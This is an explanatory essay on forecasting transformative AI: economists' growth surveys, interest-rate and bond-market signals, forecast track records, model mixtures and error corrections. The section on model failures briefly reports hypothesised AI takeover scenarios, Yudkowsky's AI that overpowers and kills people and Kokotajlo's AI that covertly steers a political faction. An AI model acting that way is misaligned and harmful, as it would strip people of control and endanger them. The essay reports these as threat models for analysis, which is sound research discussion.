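| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research | Writes literature reviews like a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Reduces years of research to months or days |
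| Freelance software work | Half of the jobs that take a person a day | Almost all jobs that take five days | Better than every freelancer |
| Robots | Unload dishwashers in some homes | Do the dishes as fast as people | Can help in any home or factory |
| Economists' average probability | 39% | 47% | 14% |
| Economists' median for US growth, 2025–2029 | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |

The groups differed little about the next few years and more about the middle of the century.

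| | Probability of moderate or rapid progress | Growth 2025–2029 | Same, if progress is rapid | Growth 2045–2049 | Same, if progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The economists expect faster growth than governments, banks and other institutions do. Eight of nine forecasts from these institutions put growth for 2025–2029 between 1.9 and 2.1 percent. But no group's median forecast is close to 30 percent, even for a scenario where AI surpasses people at most mental and physical work.

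The survey could easily have missed a belief in a small chance of explosive growth, because it asked only for a median and the 10th and 90th percentiles. Someone who expects about 3.5 percent growth but sees a 5 percent chance of 30 percent would give nearly the same three numbers as someone who rules out 30 percent, even though their average expectations would be 4.8 and 3.5 percent. To combine the answers, the institute fitted a bell curve to each person's numbers and counted any growth above 10 percent as 10 percent, which removed extreme outcomes from the combined results. The institute also concedes that respondents may have stayed too close to the historical figures, which the survey displayed prominently.

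Cunningham had argued that forecasters disagree mainly about how good AI will become, and much less about economics. To test this, the institute broke down the variation in the economists' forecasts of growth for 2025–2029. Each economist's own uncertainty accounted for more than 80 percent of the variation, disagreement about growth within a given scenario for 16 percent, and disagreement about the probability of the scenarios for only 0.3 percent.

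The method partly guarantees this result. The institute merged the slow and moderate scenarios for the calculation, so a dispute about which of those two is likelier counts as a dispute about economics. And since most of the economists think rapid progress would add only about a percentage point of growth, their forecasts hardly depend on how likely they consider it. The rapid forecast is better evidence against Cunningham. When told to assume AI that outperforms people at most work, economists still expect about a ninth of the growth that Davidson calls explosive, and different expectations about AI can't explain all of that gap.

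### Interest rates as a forecast

Investors lose money when they are wrong, which is a better incentive than an hourly fee. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, propose inferring investors' expectations from real interest rates, meaning interest rates after inflation. People who expect to be much richer have less reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them later. People who expect to be dead have no reason to save at all. In both cases, borrowers have to offer more interest to attract lenders. The standard formula is

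*r* = ρ + *d* + γ*g*

where *r* is the real interest rate, ρ is people's impatience, *d* is the yearly probability of extinction and *g* is the growth of consumption. The parameter γ measures how fast an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If γ is 1 and everyone expects growth to go from 2 to 30 percent, the interest rate rises by 28 percentage points.

Uncertain investors would move rates much less. Suppose they see a probability *q* that repayment in *h* years will be worthless to them, because humanity has died out or because everyone already has all they could want. To make up for this, one plus the yearly interest rate has to rise by a factor of

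(1 − *q*)^(−1/*h*)

| Probability that repayment is worthless | Added to a 10-year rate | Added to a 30-year rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 25% | 2.9 points | 1.0 points |
| 50% | 7.2 points | 2.3 points |
| 75% | 15 points | 4.7 points |

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made their argument in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. They noted that real rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within that time or investors were badly mistaken. By the calculation above, low rates are good evidence that investors do not think transformative AI probable in that period, but poor evidence that they dismiss it. A 10 percent chance adds only 0.4 percentage points to a 30-year rate, and government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can easily move the rate by that much.

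The argument also requires that real interest rates follow expected growth in practice, which earlier studies had put in doubt. Chow and colleagues measured real rates directly from the yields on inflation-linked bonds in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Higher rates tended to precede faster growth over the next 10, 15 and 20 years. They found a similar link in 89 countries with professional inflation forecasts. None of this growth was close to 30 percent, the case that matters most, so applying the formula there is an extrapolation.

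Share prices are harder to interpret because fast growth raises future profits, but the higher interest rates that come with it make those profits worth less today. A risk of extinction also lowers share prices, so the effects of hope and fear about AI could cancel out.

Several objections concern the formula itself. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) argues that the effect depends on the kind of economic growth. If growth consists mainly of new products, people far richer than today may still value an extra dollar and keep saving. Rates could also rise for a reason other than growth. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete for wealth because the richest will control most of the AI labour. In the model, this competition alone raises interest rates substantially before the technology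 arrives. Investors who expect a transformation may also have little reason to bet on it because, as with Moll's bet, they would be paid when extra money was worth least to them.

### Bond prices when new AI models appear

If the argument is right, news of faster AI progress should raise interest rates. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at US government bonds around 30 major model releases from November 2022 to December 2025. Long-term yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The fall was concentrated around releases after which forecasters on the website Metaculus expected AGI sooner.

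Taken literally, the standard model implies that the average release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 points. It would be odd for good news about AI to do either. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations:

- AI may enrich people who own shares, while the people whose saving sets bond prices expect to lose.
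- The gains may go to rich households that save most of their income, which increases the demand for safe investments.
- Growth may improve the government's finances and so make its debt safer. Howard Kung and James Paron, who have studied this effect, discuss the puzzle in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*.

Greater uncertainty about the future could also lead people to save more, but Andrews and Farboodi find that it explains little of the fall.

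*Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (Björkegren, 2025) covers a wider sample of 47 models, of which 23 had open weights, meaning that anyone could download and run them. Yields fell by about 0.1 percentage points around closed releases and rose by about as much around open ones, so the overall effect was close to zero. AGI forecasts, however, moved in much the same way around both kinds. This makes the pattern more puzzling, because yields should also have moved in the same direction if investors were responding to the arrival date of AGI. Björkegren also points out that the closed releases of 2023 and 2024 would together have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, a very large effect when those yields averaged about 4.25 percent.

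Bond prices seem to react to AI, but nobody yet knows which of investors' beliefs explains the reaction. The level of long-term rates is still useful for ruling out the idea that investors are confident of explosive growth soon.

### How forecasts of AI progress have fared

Forecasts of AI's abilities and sales have reached their target dates much sooner than forecasts of growth. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of ability and sales forecasts with what happened. In the table, annualised revenue is the current rate of sales scaled up to a year.

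| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by end of 2025 |
| METR's 80 percent time horizon | 3 hours by end of 2026 (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
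| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company | $38 billion in September 2026 (*AI 2027*) | about $65 billion |
| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | about 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |

Todd's own forecasts for the two tests were higher than most, so the typical forecaster did worse than the table shows. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the heads of AI companies were generally too optimistic, and only slightly. What they predicted for the next six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. Todd's median forecast for revenue, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may also turn out to be too optimistic.

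He gives two reasons for his errors. AI had begun to improve faster in 2024, and he could not tell in early 2025 whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old and new trends. He also misjudged how test scores rise. The same amount of progress that takes a system from 2 to 4 percent takes it from 10 to 20 percent, not to 12.

These seven misses are correlated. Better models raise test scores, time horizons and sales together, so one mistake about the pace of progress produces errors on all of them. Forecasters have sometimes done well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* examined a different group, whose median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40 percent, close to the actual result of 40.7 percent. The group's forecasts were too low by 20 points on Cybench, a test of hacking skills, and by 13 points on a test of simple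 computer tasks. Its FrontierMath forecast for 2025 was higher than Todd's for a year later, so the choice of forecasters can matter more than how far ahead they forecast.

### The effect on output so far

Most forecasters also expected AI to have no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and Todd counts this as correct. In *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, the economist Furman (2026) estimated the effect of the boom in data centres by running a model of the US economy with and without the extra investment. The Federal Reserve uses this model, FRB/US, for forecasting.

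By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3 percent of GDP. Furman assumes that about three-quarters of this went on imports, which add to other countries' output instead of America's. The rest raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent. Higher share prices also led shareholders to spend more, which brings the total increase in GDP to about 0.6 percent and lowers unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Furman stresses that this is only one model. If imports make up more of the spending than he assumes, as trade figures suggest, the effect is smaller. He estimates that if the boom in building and share prices ended, growth would be about half a percentage point lower the next year.

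Both figures describe the demand from building and rising wealth, not what AI can do. A boom in a useless product with the same costs would have had much the same effect. Furman's simulation leaves out any productivity gain. He thinks one may be starting but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) also find, in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that AI's effect on overall productivity has been small so far. US productivity growth picked up in recent years, but mostly before generative AI, which produces text and images, was widely used.

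### Consequences for long-range growth forecasts

Forecasts of AI's abilities and revenue were mostly too low, while productivity has barely moved. These results are consistent because AI companies are still small relative to the economy. Annualised revenue of $100 billion is about 0.3 percent of US GDP. Revenue could be double or half what forecasters expected without visibly changing growth.

The underestimates of AI progress count against economic forecasts that assume slow progress, such as Acemoglu's. They count much less against the economists in the survey, whose median growth forecast for 2025–2029 would rise only from 2.5 to 3.3 percent if they became certain of rapid progress. In February 2026 a separate panel gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the survey's respondents had, but made much the same economic forecasts. Test scores cannot settle whether these economists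 are wrong about growth, because that depends on whether they misjudge what very capable AI would do to an economy.

Weak productivity growth so far does not show that forecasts of small effects are right, because large effects could still come later, as they did with electricity. Suppose that small effects by 2026 were 95 percent likely if growth stays near its trend until 2050, and 85 percent likely if growth becomes explosive, passing 30 percent a year, before then. Observing small effects would then lower a 20 percent estimate of the chance of explosive growth to about 18 percent. The evidence is stronger against models that predict explosive growth very early, such as GATE with its default settings.

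Accurate GDP forecasts over a year or two are also weak evidence that a forecaster can predict GDP to 2050. Predicting about the same growth as last year works well in nearly every year, and would have failed only at the rare turning points that long-range forecasters most want to predict. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that were resolved within months or a few years, and they have not been especially good at judging AI.

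The survey will allow a better test in 2030 because it recorded forecasts for each scenario. Researchers will be able to compare actual growth only with the forecasts for the scenario that came closest to what happened. If AI progress is rapid and growth for 2025–2029 still averages about 3.3 percent, the economists will have been right about how the economy responds, even though they thought such progress unlikely. An average above 5.5 percent would be a clear failure of their forecasts, since the typical economist gave that only a 10 percent chance even with rapid progress.

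## How researchers choose and combine methods

Nobody can check the economists' forecasts for 2030 until that year is over, but governments, companies and funders have to make decisions about AI before then. They must judge how much to trust each method from incomplete evidence.

### How much evidence does a forecast need?

Many people feel that a forecast of transformative AI this century needs exceptionally strong support because the idea is so extraordinary. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky says this was his own first reaction and tries to work out what could justify it. He suggests that people usually have a simple comparison in mind. For example, someone who expects their start-up to become the next Google has to explain why it differs from all the start-ups that didn't. The comparison gives a prior, and the burden of proof is the evidence needed to move from that prior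 to the forecast.

Karnofsky's belief that this century has a 15 to 30 percent chance of being the most important of all needs the most evidence. People have existed for 500 to 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is as long as the past, a century picked at random has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation could last for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million.

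Karnofsky replies that people alive today would then be among the earliest who will ever live, which makes their time unusual. He thinks humanity could plausibly launch a lasting, galaxy-wide civilisation within the next 1,000 centuries. Each of those centuries then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one that matters most for the launch. Raising that chance to 15 percent for this century requires evidence that is about 180 times as likely if this century matters most as if it doesn't.

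Some of that evidence comes from economic history. The world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier ones together, and Karnofsky argues that it can't keep growing at the present rate for more than another 80 centuries or so. But an observer in 1900 could have listed similar facts. If such facts leave five candidate centuries, each has a 20 percent chance, which is within Karnofsky's range, but if they leave 50, each has only a 2 percent chance.

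Davidson's semi-informative prior requires much weaker evidence. The last column of this table shows how much more likely the evidence must be if transformative AI arrives by the given year than if it does not.

| Arrival by | Davidson's prior | Karnofsky's forecast | Strength of evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | at least 10% | 1.3 times |
| 2060 | 13% | 50% | 6.7 times |
| 2100 | 20% | 67% | 8 times |

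Karnofsky is especially sceptical that transformative AI will arrive by 2036, because economic growth has been steady for two centuries. He finds later dates less surprising because growth accelerated over the much longer historical record.

He finds the complaint that people have always said AI was coming soon less convincing. A review by Open Philanthropy found one main period of excessive optimism, from 1956 to 1973. After that, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, and the excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about commercial programs for narrow tasks. One failed wave of forecasts justifies some caution, but is too little to establish a rule.

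Davidson argues that people who want to rule out explosive growth also bear a burden of proof, because they have to reject every theory that makes it plausible. That is hard for anyone who admits to not knowing why growth sped up in the past. He estimates the probability of explosive growth this century at 10 percent or more, multiplying a chance above 30 percent that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance above one third that it then causes such growth. His argument is a good one against a probability near zero, but it doesn't show that 3 percent is too low.

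### Matching the method to the question

When the AI Futures Project chose a forecasting method in December 2025, it compared the alternatives in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*. The forecasters saw no expert consensus to follow. They thought every forecaster has to weigh arguments about questions such as whether AI can learn on the job, but that nobody can reliably combine so many considerations without numbers. Their best guess was that extrapolating trends has worked better than intuition alone.

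They were more favourable to brain anchors, because around 2000 both Kurzweil and Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, used them to predict AGI in the late 2020s. But Moravec used the same approach to predict 2010, and eleven years later changed his date to 2040, so a good forecast from this method may be partly due to luck. They chose to extrapolate test scores instead.

Their method suits a question about when AI will automate programming, but a question about wages requires a model with workers and employers in it. The method also has to include whatever people are arguing about. Researchers can't use Korinek and colleagues' scenario model to settle whether AI research will accelerate itself, because AI does no research in that model.

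The time span matters too. Davidson relies more on recent growth to forecast the near future and more on the long record for distant dates. He applies similar reasoning to current statistics, which show no sign of explosive growth. He treats this as a reason to doubt that such growth will come within about 20 years, but as weak evidence about the second half of the century.

Researchers also need inputs they can measure, and sometimes have to choose between an input that is easier to measure and one that is more relevant. In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues preferred coding uplift to time horizons because they had a clearer idea of how much uplift full automation requires, although time horizons are easier to measure. Some of the best evidence on AI's contribution to research is also closed to outsiders, such as the redacted parts of METR's assessment of Anthropic. Four researchers spent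 11 weeks at the company for that assessment, according to Mother Jones.

The decision being made determines which part of a forecast matters. As of August 2026, Lifland and colleagues expected AI to be able to replace a leading company's programmers by these dates, assuming no deliberate slowdown.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
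| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

A security agency that wants to keep its chance of being too late below 10 percent has almost the same deadline whichever forecaster it believes, but a university planning computer science courses for the 2040s would need to know which forecaster is right.

### Weighted mixtures

A researcher who can't choose between two models can give each a weight and average their probabilities. Cotra's brain anchors give a 47 percent chance of transformative AI by 2050, and Davidson's prior gives 11 percent. With equal weights the result is

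0.5 × 47% + 0.5 × 11% = 29%

With 80 percent of the weight on Cotra's model it is 40 percent, and with 80 percent on Davidson's it is 18 percent.

Epoch AI weighted five models in a review that includes forecasts from 2022. Eight of its staff each divided 100 percent among the models according to how likely they thought each model's assumptions and method were to be essentially right.

| Model | Average weight | Range of weights | Probability by 2050 |
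|---|---|---|---|
| Brain anchors (Cotra) | 50% | 14–83% | 47% |
| Semi-informative prior (Davidson) | 28% | 8–50% | 11% |
| Intervals between growth modes, based on Hanson's work | 16% | 4–29% | 8% |
| Number of insights that AI still needs | 3% | 0–15% | 8% |
| Computer simulation of a scanned human brain | 3% | 0–7% | 25% |

The combined probability by 2050 averaged 27 percent. Everyone used the same five models but weighted them differently, so multiplying each person's weights by the last column gives results from 16 to 41 percent.

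The method of averaging can matter even more. Epoch AI also combined five judgement-based forecasts, using the geometric mean of the odds. For two forecasts, this means multiplying their odds and taking the square root. Probabilities of 47 and 11 percent then combine to 25 percent, close to their ordinary average of 29 percent. But probabilities of 50 and 0.1 percent combine to 3 percent, far below their ordinary average of 25 percent.

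Epoch AI used the ordinary average for models because it treated them as competing sets of assumptions, so each model's weight is the chance that its assumptions are right. It used the geometric mean for people's forecasts because each person has already taken many possibilities into account. This distinction is sensible because a model with a 50 percent forecast and a 50 percent chance of being right adds 25 percentage points on its own, so the combined probability can't be as low as 3 percent.

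Combining models with different growth rates requires more care. Suppose a planner gives 80 percent weight to a model with 3 percent annual growth and 20 percent weight to a model with 30 percent annual growth. After 15 years, the economy is 1.6 times its starting size in the first model and 51 times in the second. The weighted average is 11.5 times, equivalent to steady growth of about 18 percent a year, which neither model predicts. The planner would do better to keep the two outcomes separate and check how a plan would perform in each.

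### Allowing for errors in the model

A mixture only covers models that somebody has built. All of them may be wrong, and Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. They were writing about the risk that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, which physicists had calculated to be extremely small. Such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. The full probability is

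P(event) = P(event if sound) × P(sound) + P(event if flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose a growth model gives a 1 percent chance of explosive growth by some date. An economist thinks the model is 90 percent likely to be right, and would put the chance of explosive growth at 20 percent if it is wrong. The economist's combined estimate is 0.01 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.029, or 2.9 percent. More than two-thirds of this comes from the possibility that the model is wrong, so the economist would learn more from a better estimate of how far to trust the model than from further work on its inputs.

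The table shows the corrected probability for other models and levels of trust, keeping the 20 percent.

| Model's probability | Trusted at 99% | Trusted at 90% | Trusted at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2.0% | 10% |
| 1% | 1.2% | 2.9% | 10.5% |
| 10% | 10.1% | 11% | 15% |
| 40% | 39.8% | 38% | 30% |
| 99% | 98.2% | 91% | 60% |

The correction matters most for extreme probabilities. At 90 percent trust, it raises a probability of 0.01 percent to 2 percent but hardly changes one of 40 percent. It also lowers very high probabilities, so it counts against being nearly certain either that explosive growth will happen or that it won't.

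Ord and colleagues divide an argument into theory, model and calculations to estimate how far to trust it. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because its theory left out radioactive heating, which nobody yet knew about. In 1954 an American nuclear test released 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8, because the designers' model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Calculation errors are often mundane, and audits have found mistakes in about 88 percent of spreadsheets in real use.

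A forecast of AI progress can fail because its theory, its model or its arithmetic is wrong. If a researcher is 95 percent sure that effective compute largely determines ability, 80 percent sure that the model describes the relationship well enough, and 99 percent sure of the arithmetic, their confidence in the forecast is 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.99, or about 75 percent.

Ord and colleagues admit that the probability to use if the model is wrong is harder to estimate. One option is a prior that doesn't depend on the model, such as Davidson's. This at least prevents someone who rejects the model from assuming, without further argument, that nothing unusual will happen.

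Trust in a model should also change with its record. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues used METR's assessment to infer that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of a speed-up at least that large by November below 4 percent. Suppose someone had been 80 percent confident in the model and thought such a speed-up 30 percent likely if the model was wrong. Bayes' rule would lower their confidence to about 35 percent. The reduction should be smaller in practice, because METR's estimate is uncertain.

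The forecasters kept the model but discarded the simulations that did not match METR's estimate. In the remaining simulations, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. This method uses the new evidence efficiently, but the result depends on a small share of simulations that the forecasters had considered unlikely. They also had no firm explanation of why the original model had been wrong.

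### Adjusting the output by judgement

Lifland and Kokotajlo don't treat their model's output as their own forecast. In December 2025, Lifland added a year and a half to the model's forecast for automated coding to allow for a possible shortage of training data and for undiscovered mistakes. He also changed the year by which he was 90 percent confident that automated coding would arrive, from 2062 to 2085. But he expected faster progress after that point than the model did. He raised the chance that superintelligence would follow within three years from the model's 43 percent to 60 percent, because the model left out AI's effect on chip design and production.

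Kokotajlo's intuition was that automated coding was less than five years away. He decided that his intuition was probably wrong where it conflicted with the model, but he still moved the model's dates back a year out of caution and widened the range in both directions. In August 2026 Halstead judged the model's forecast too certain and lowered the probability of automated coding by January 2030 from 70 to 60 percent.

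Giving reasons and sizes for such adjustments lets other people disagree with one of them without rejecting the whole forecast. The adjustments can still be wrong, because unknown errors can make a forecast too late as well as too early. Lifland adjusted the *AI 2027* model's date for the superhuman coder from December 2028 to 2030, which looked right a year ago. He now expects AI that can replace all of a company's researchers, a harder milestone, in 2027. If he is right, the unadjusted date was closer.

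### When agreement means little

Agreement between methods is reassuring only if the methods could have failed separately. Suppose two methods each have a 10 percent chance of failing. If their failures are independent, the chance that both fail is 1 percent. If half of each method's failures come from a shared cause, that chance is about 5 percent.

Models and forecasts in this field often share origins. Davidson's prior and takeoff model, Cotra's anchors and Roodman's growth model were all Open Philanthropy projects, and Karnofsky, who relied on several of them, helped to run the organisation. In Epoch AI's review, Cotra's and Karnofsky's personal forecasts together received 29 percent of the weight among judgement-based forecasts. Cotra's forecast came from an updated version of her own model, and Karnofsky's also drew on that model. Some of the same evidence therefore enters both the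 review's average of models and its average of judgement-based forecasts.

In August 2026 Kokotajlo was struck that methods based on time horizons, coding uplift and revenue gave nearly the same date for automated coding, and he became somewhat more confident. But he had chosen the inputs for all three methods, which also relied on the same projection of effective compute. By November the forecasters had added several simpler methods, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These used METR's findings at Anthropic, Anthropic's record of how much research it had automated, and workers' reports of how much AI helped them. If Anthropic is unusual, or its staff exaggerate, several of these methods will be wrong in the same direction.

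### Choosing inputs to get a comfortable answer

When modellers choose inputs by judgement, they can favour values that produce the answer they expect. Lifland and colleagues concede that they may have done this unconsciously, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing. For example, Anthropic's revenue had grown tenfold a year for several years, but they used a current rate of five- to sevenfold because they expected growth to slow. That is reasonable, but a forecaster who wanted a later date could have made the same choice.

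Some readers suspect that Cotra's date of about 2050 was one that respectable people could accept in 2020, and that she would have adjusted something else if she had assumed faster algorithmic progress. The rough calculation for the medium-horizon anchor tests part of this suspicion. It gives 2048 with her two-year halving time for algorithms and 2044 with the 16 months from the image-recognition study. Her caution about algorithms made the date only about four years later, and most of the error came from the lack of better data.

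This doesn't show that the other inputs were independent of prevailing opinion. In 2022 Cotra moved her median forecast for transformative AI to 2040, 12 years earlier than her forecast two years before. She used the same basic model, but partly lowered the date by relaxing her standard for what would count as transformative. Since the model's results can change this much largely through her judgements, using it doesn't prevent a general shift in opinion from affecting her forecast.

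### What sensitivity analysis catches

In a detailed model, it can be hard to see how much the result depends on a single number. Sensitivity analysis looks for such numbers by changing the inputs, usually one at a time, and recording how much the result changes. The analysis below uses the same rough calculation and ignores Cotra's limits on each trend. The range for algorithms covers the studies that Astral Codex Ten quotes from her report.

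| Input | Range | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Computation required | 10^31 to 10^38 operations | 2039 to 2056 |
| Time for better algorithms to halve it | 13 to 36 months | 2042 to 2052 |
| Time for the price of computation to halve | 2 to 3 years | 2047 to 2050 |

This analysis would have shown in 2020 that algorithms deserved much more attention than the price of computation. It would also have suggested that the computation required mattered most, and would have missed how quickly algorithms then improved. They improved about threefold a year, so the computation needed for the same result halved every seven or eight months. That rate gives a date of 2036, earlier than any in the table. The analysis can only be as good as the ranges chosen for its inputs, and people tend to choose narrow ranges for inputs they haven't studied much.

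Cotra discussed which inputs mattered and let readers change them, but her model still gave less than a 10 percent chance to dates as early as the typical forecast of February 2026. Varying all the inputs together across the ranges Hobbhahn wanted, rather than one at a time, would also have shown the combined effect of errors that push the result in the same direction.

Varying a model's inputs cannot show the effect of a mechanism that its equations leave out. Cotra's model, for example, has no input for AI speeding up its own development, so varying every input would not show what happens when it does. Ord and colleagues recommend having other people repeat the calculations and build independent models of the same risk. They also suggest dividing the work between two teams that repeatedly criticise each other's work, one trying to assess the risk objectively and the other trying to show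 that the danger is real.

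## Questions for which no adequate model exists

A growth model can't show whether AI will concentrate political power or kill everyone, because neither outcome is in its equations. Researchers have found other ways to study such questions, and the right one depends on why the usual models fail.

### Four ways a model can fail

A model of economic output may measure the wrong thing. The AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed that if powerful AI arrives gradually, world output will double within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that he expected growth of about 5 percent a year until AI suddenly kills everyone. He argued that regulation and habit keep new technology from affecting output quickly. Scientists can already design a vaccine in a day, for example, and nearly all the delay comes afterwards.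 An AI able to overpower people would not have to wait for approval, so it could act before output rose much.

Yudkowsky's main example of a sudden jump is the difference between chimpanzees and humans. Chimpanzees have almost all of the human brain's machinery but far less than a tenth of humans' effect on the world. Christiano's explanation is that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers try to make every AI system useful, so AI should improve more smoothly. If Yudkowsky is right, ordinary GDP growth is not evidence of safety. But his forecast is also very hard to test, since it implies nothing unusual in the statistics until it is too late.

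Kokotajlo makes a weaker claim in *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds*. He cares about the point of no return, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risks of AI, and thinks it could come years before or after growth speeds up. As a precedent, he notes that European powers ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, although world output was still close to its ancient trend. He warns against relying heavily on this analogy.

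A second kind of failure occurs when no data exist to estimate a parameter. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Charles Jones (2023) weighs economic growth against extinction using risks of 1 and 2 percent a year, which he calls "completely made up". Such risks can't be estimated from past frequency because humanity has never gone extinct.

Equations can also fail when researchers apply them far outside the observed range. Jones compares formulas for how much people value extra income, all of which give the same value for a year of life at today's incomes. When he applies them to infinite income, one formula implies that a 93 percent risk of extinction would be worth taking to reach it, and another puts the limit at 7 percent. Evidence from present incomes can't show which formula is closer to the truth.

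People and institutions respond to events in ways that no model includes. For example, in the extreme case of the 2026 scenario model, 18 percent of cognitive workers are unemployed in 2030, but the model does not include any changes governments might make to the law in response.

### Power, public order, work and extinction

Forecasts of political power suffer mainly from the first and last of these failures. Kokotajlo imagines an AI that costs $1 million a day to run and becomes the power behind a political faction. That is $365 million a year, or about three millionths of world output, so its rise would not show up in growth figures. In *The Economics of Transformative AI*, a research summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research, Korinek warns of a vicious cycle in which inequality erodes democracy and weaker democracy increases inequality. A modeller could easily write this cycle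 as two equations, but the parameters would be hard to choose because no democracy has ever had a labour share close to zero.

Economic models can estimate unemployment, which is one cause of public disorder, but not whether disorder will follow. The same unemployment rate can lead to riots in one country and only to longer benefit queues in another. O'Neill and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI-generated misinformation weakens institutions and therefore the oversight of AI. The size of this effect depends on how courts, police forces and news organisations respond.

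Economists can analyze the meaning people find in work, but they can't quantify it. Korinek argues that if this meaning is a private benefit, like a pleasant office, governments have no special reason to protect jobs, since people who value work enough can keep doing it for little or no pay. The case for intervening is stronger if work also benefits others, for example by supporting friendships and political stability, or if people underestimate how much it benefits them. Even then, new institutions might provide the same benefits more cheaply.

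*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (Ruan, 2026) lists what people get from work besides pay, including status, skills, bargaining power and a structure for their time. Ruan argues that society would have to replace each one separately, so the number of jobs is a poor measure of the loss. Present data are of limited help. Unemployed people today live among people who work, so their unhappiness may be a poor guide to life in a society where hardly anyone works. O'Neill and colleagues cite studies in which the jobs easiest to automate were also less satisfying, but those studies used data from 2013, before AI could write or draw.

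All four failures apply to the risk of extinction. Economists have still modelled it more than the other three subjects, probably because the outcome is simply whether people survive.

### Changing one assumption

One response is to keep a standard model and change a single assumption. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, starts from

*Y* = *A* × *L*^0.25 × *K*^0.5 × *M*^0.02

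where *M* is ordinary computers and *K* is all other capital. He then replaces labour, *L*, with *H* + *U*, the sum of human workers and machines intelligent enough to do their jobs. While such machines are too expensive to build, the economy grows at the rate

(*a* + 0.25*h* + 0.02*p*) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.02)

where *a* is general technological progress (1 percent a year), *h* is population growth (1.5 percent) and *p* is the rate at which computers get cheaper (about 35 percent, which halves their price every two years). The result is 4.3 percent. Once firms build intelligent machines, labour also gets cheaper at the rate *p*, and growth becomes

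(*a* + 0.27*p*) / (1 − 0.5 − 0.27)

or 45 percent a year. Output then doubles every 18 months, or every 27 months if customers insist on people for work that receives a 5 percent share of output.

The result depends largely on *p*. If computer prices halved every four years, the second formula would give 25 percent growth. If they stopped falling, it would give 4.3 percent, no more than before the machines arrived. Wages fall as fast as computer prices, because firms won't pay a person more than the cost of a machine that does the same job. People who own capital could still become much richer.

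Hanson has applied this reasoning most fully to brain emulations, computer simulations of the connections in a particular person's brain. *If Uploads Come First* (Hanson 1994) predicted that cheap copying would lower wages while raising total wealth. Hanson later told Gizmodo that an emulation's wage would fall to the cost of its hardware, plus its share of the training cost, plus whatever it takes to get two good emulations to compete for the job. If hardware costs $5,000 a year and 100,000 copies share a $200,000 training cost, each copy has to earn only $2 more to cover its training.

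Hanson (2009) defends the method in *The economics of brain emulations*, arguing that technologists foresee inventions in some detail but predict their social effects with amateur intuitions. Standard economics at least replaces those intuitions with theories that economists have tested on other questions. But it also carries over everything the modeller did not change, such as property law and competitive labour markets, and a world with billions of emulations might give them votes or forbid copying them. Hanson maintains that most of the predictions in his book *The Age of Em* would survive even if his critics' main objections were correct. In *Hanson's Predictions*, the economist Bryan Caplan tests this claim on five randomly chosen pages of the book and is sceptical.

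### Adding the risk of extinction

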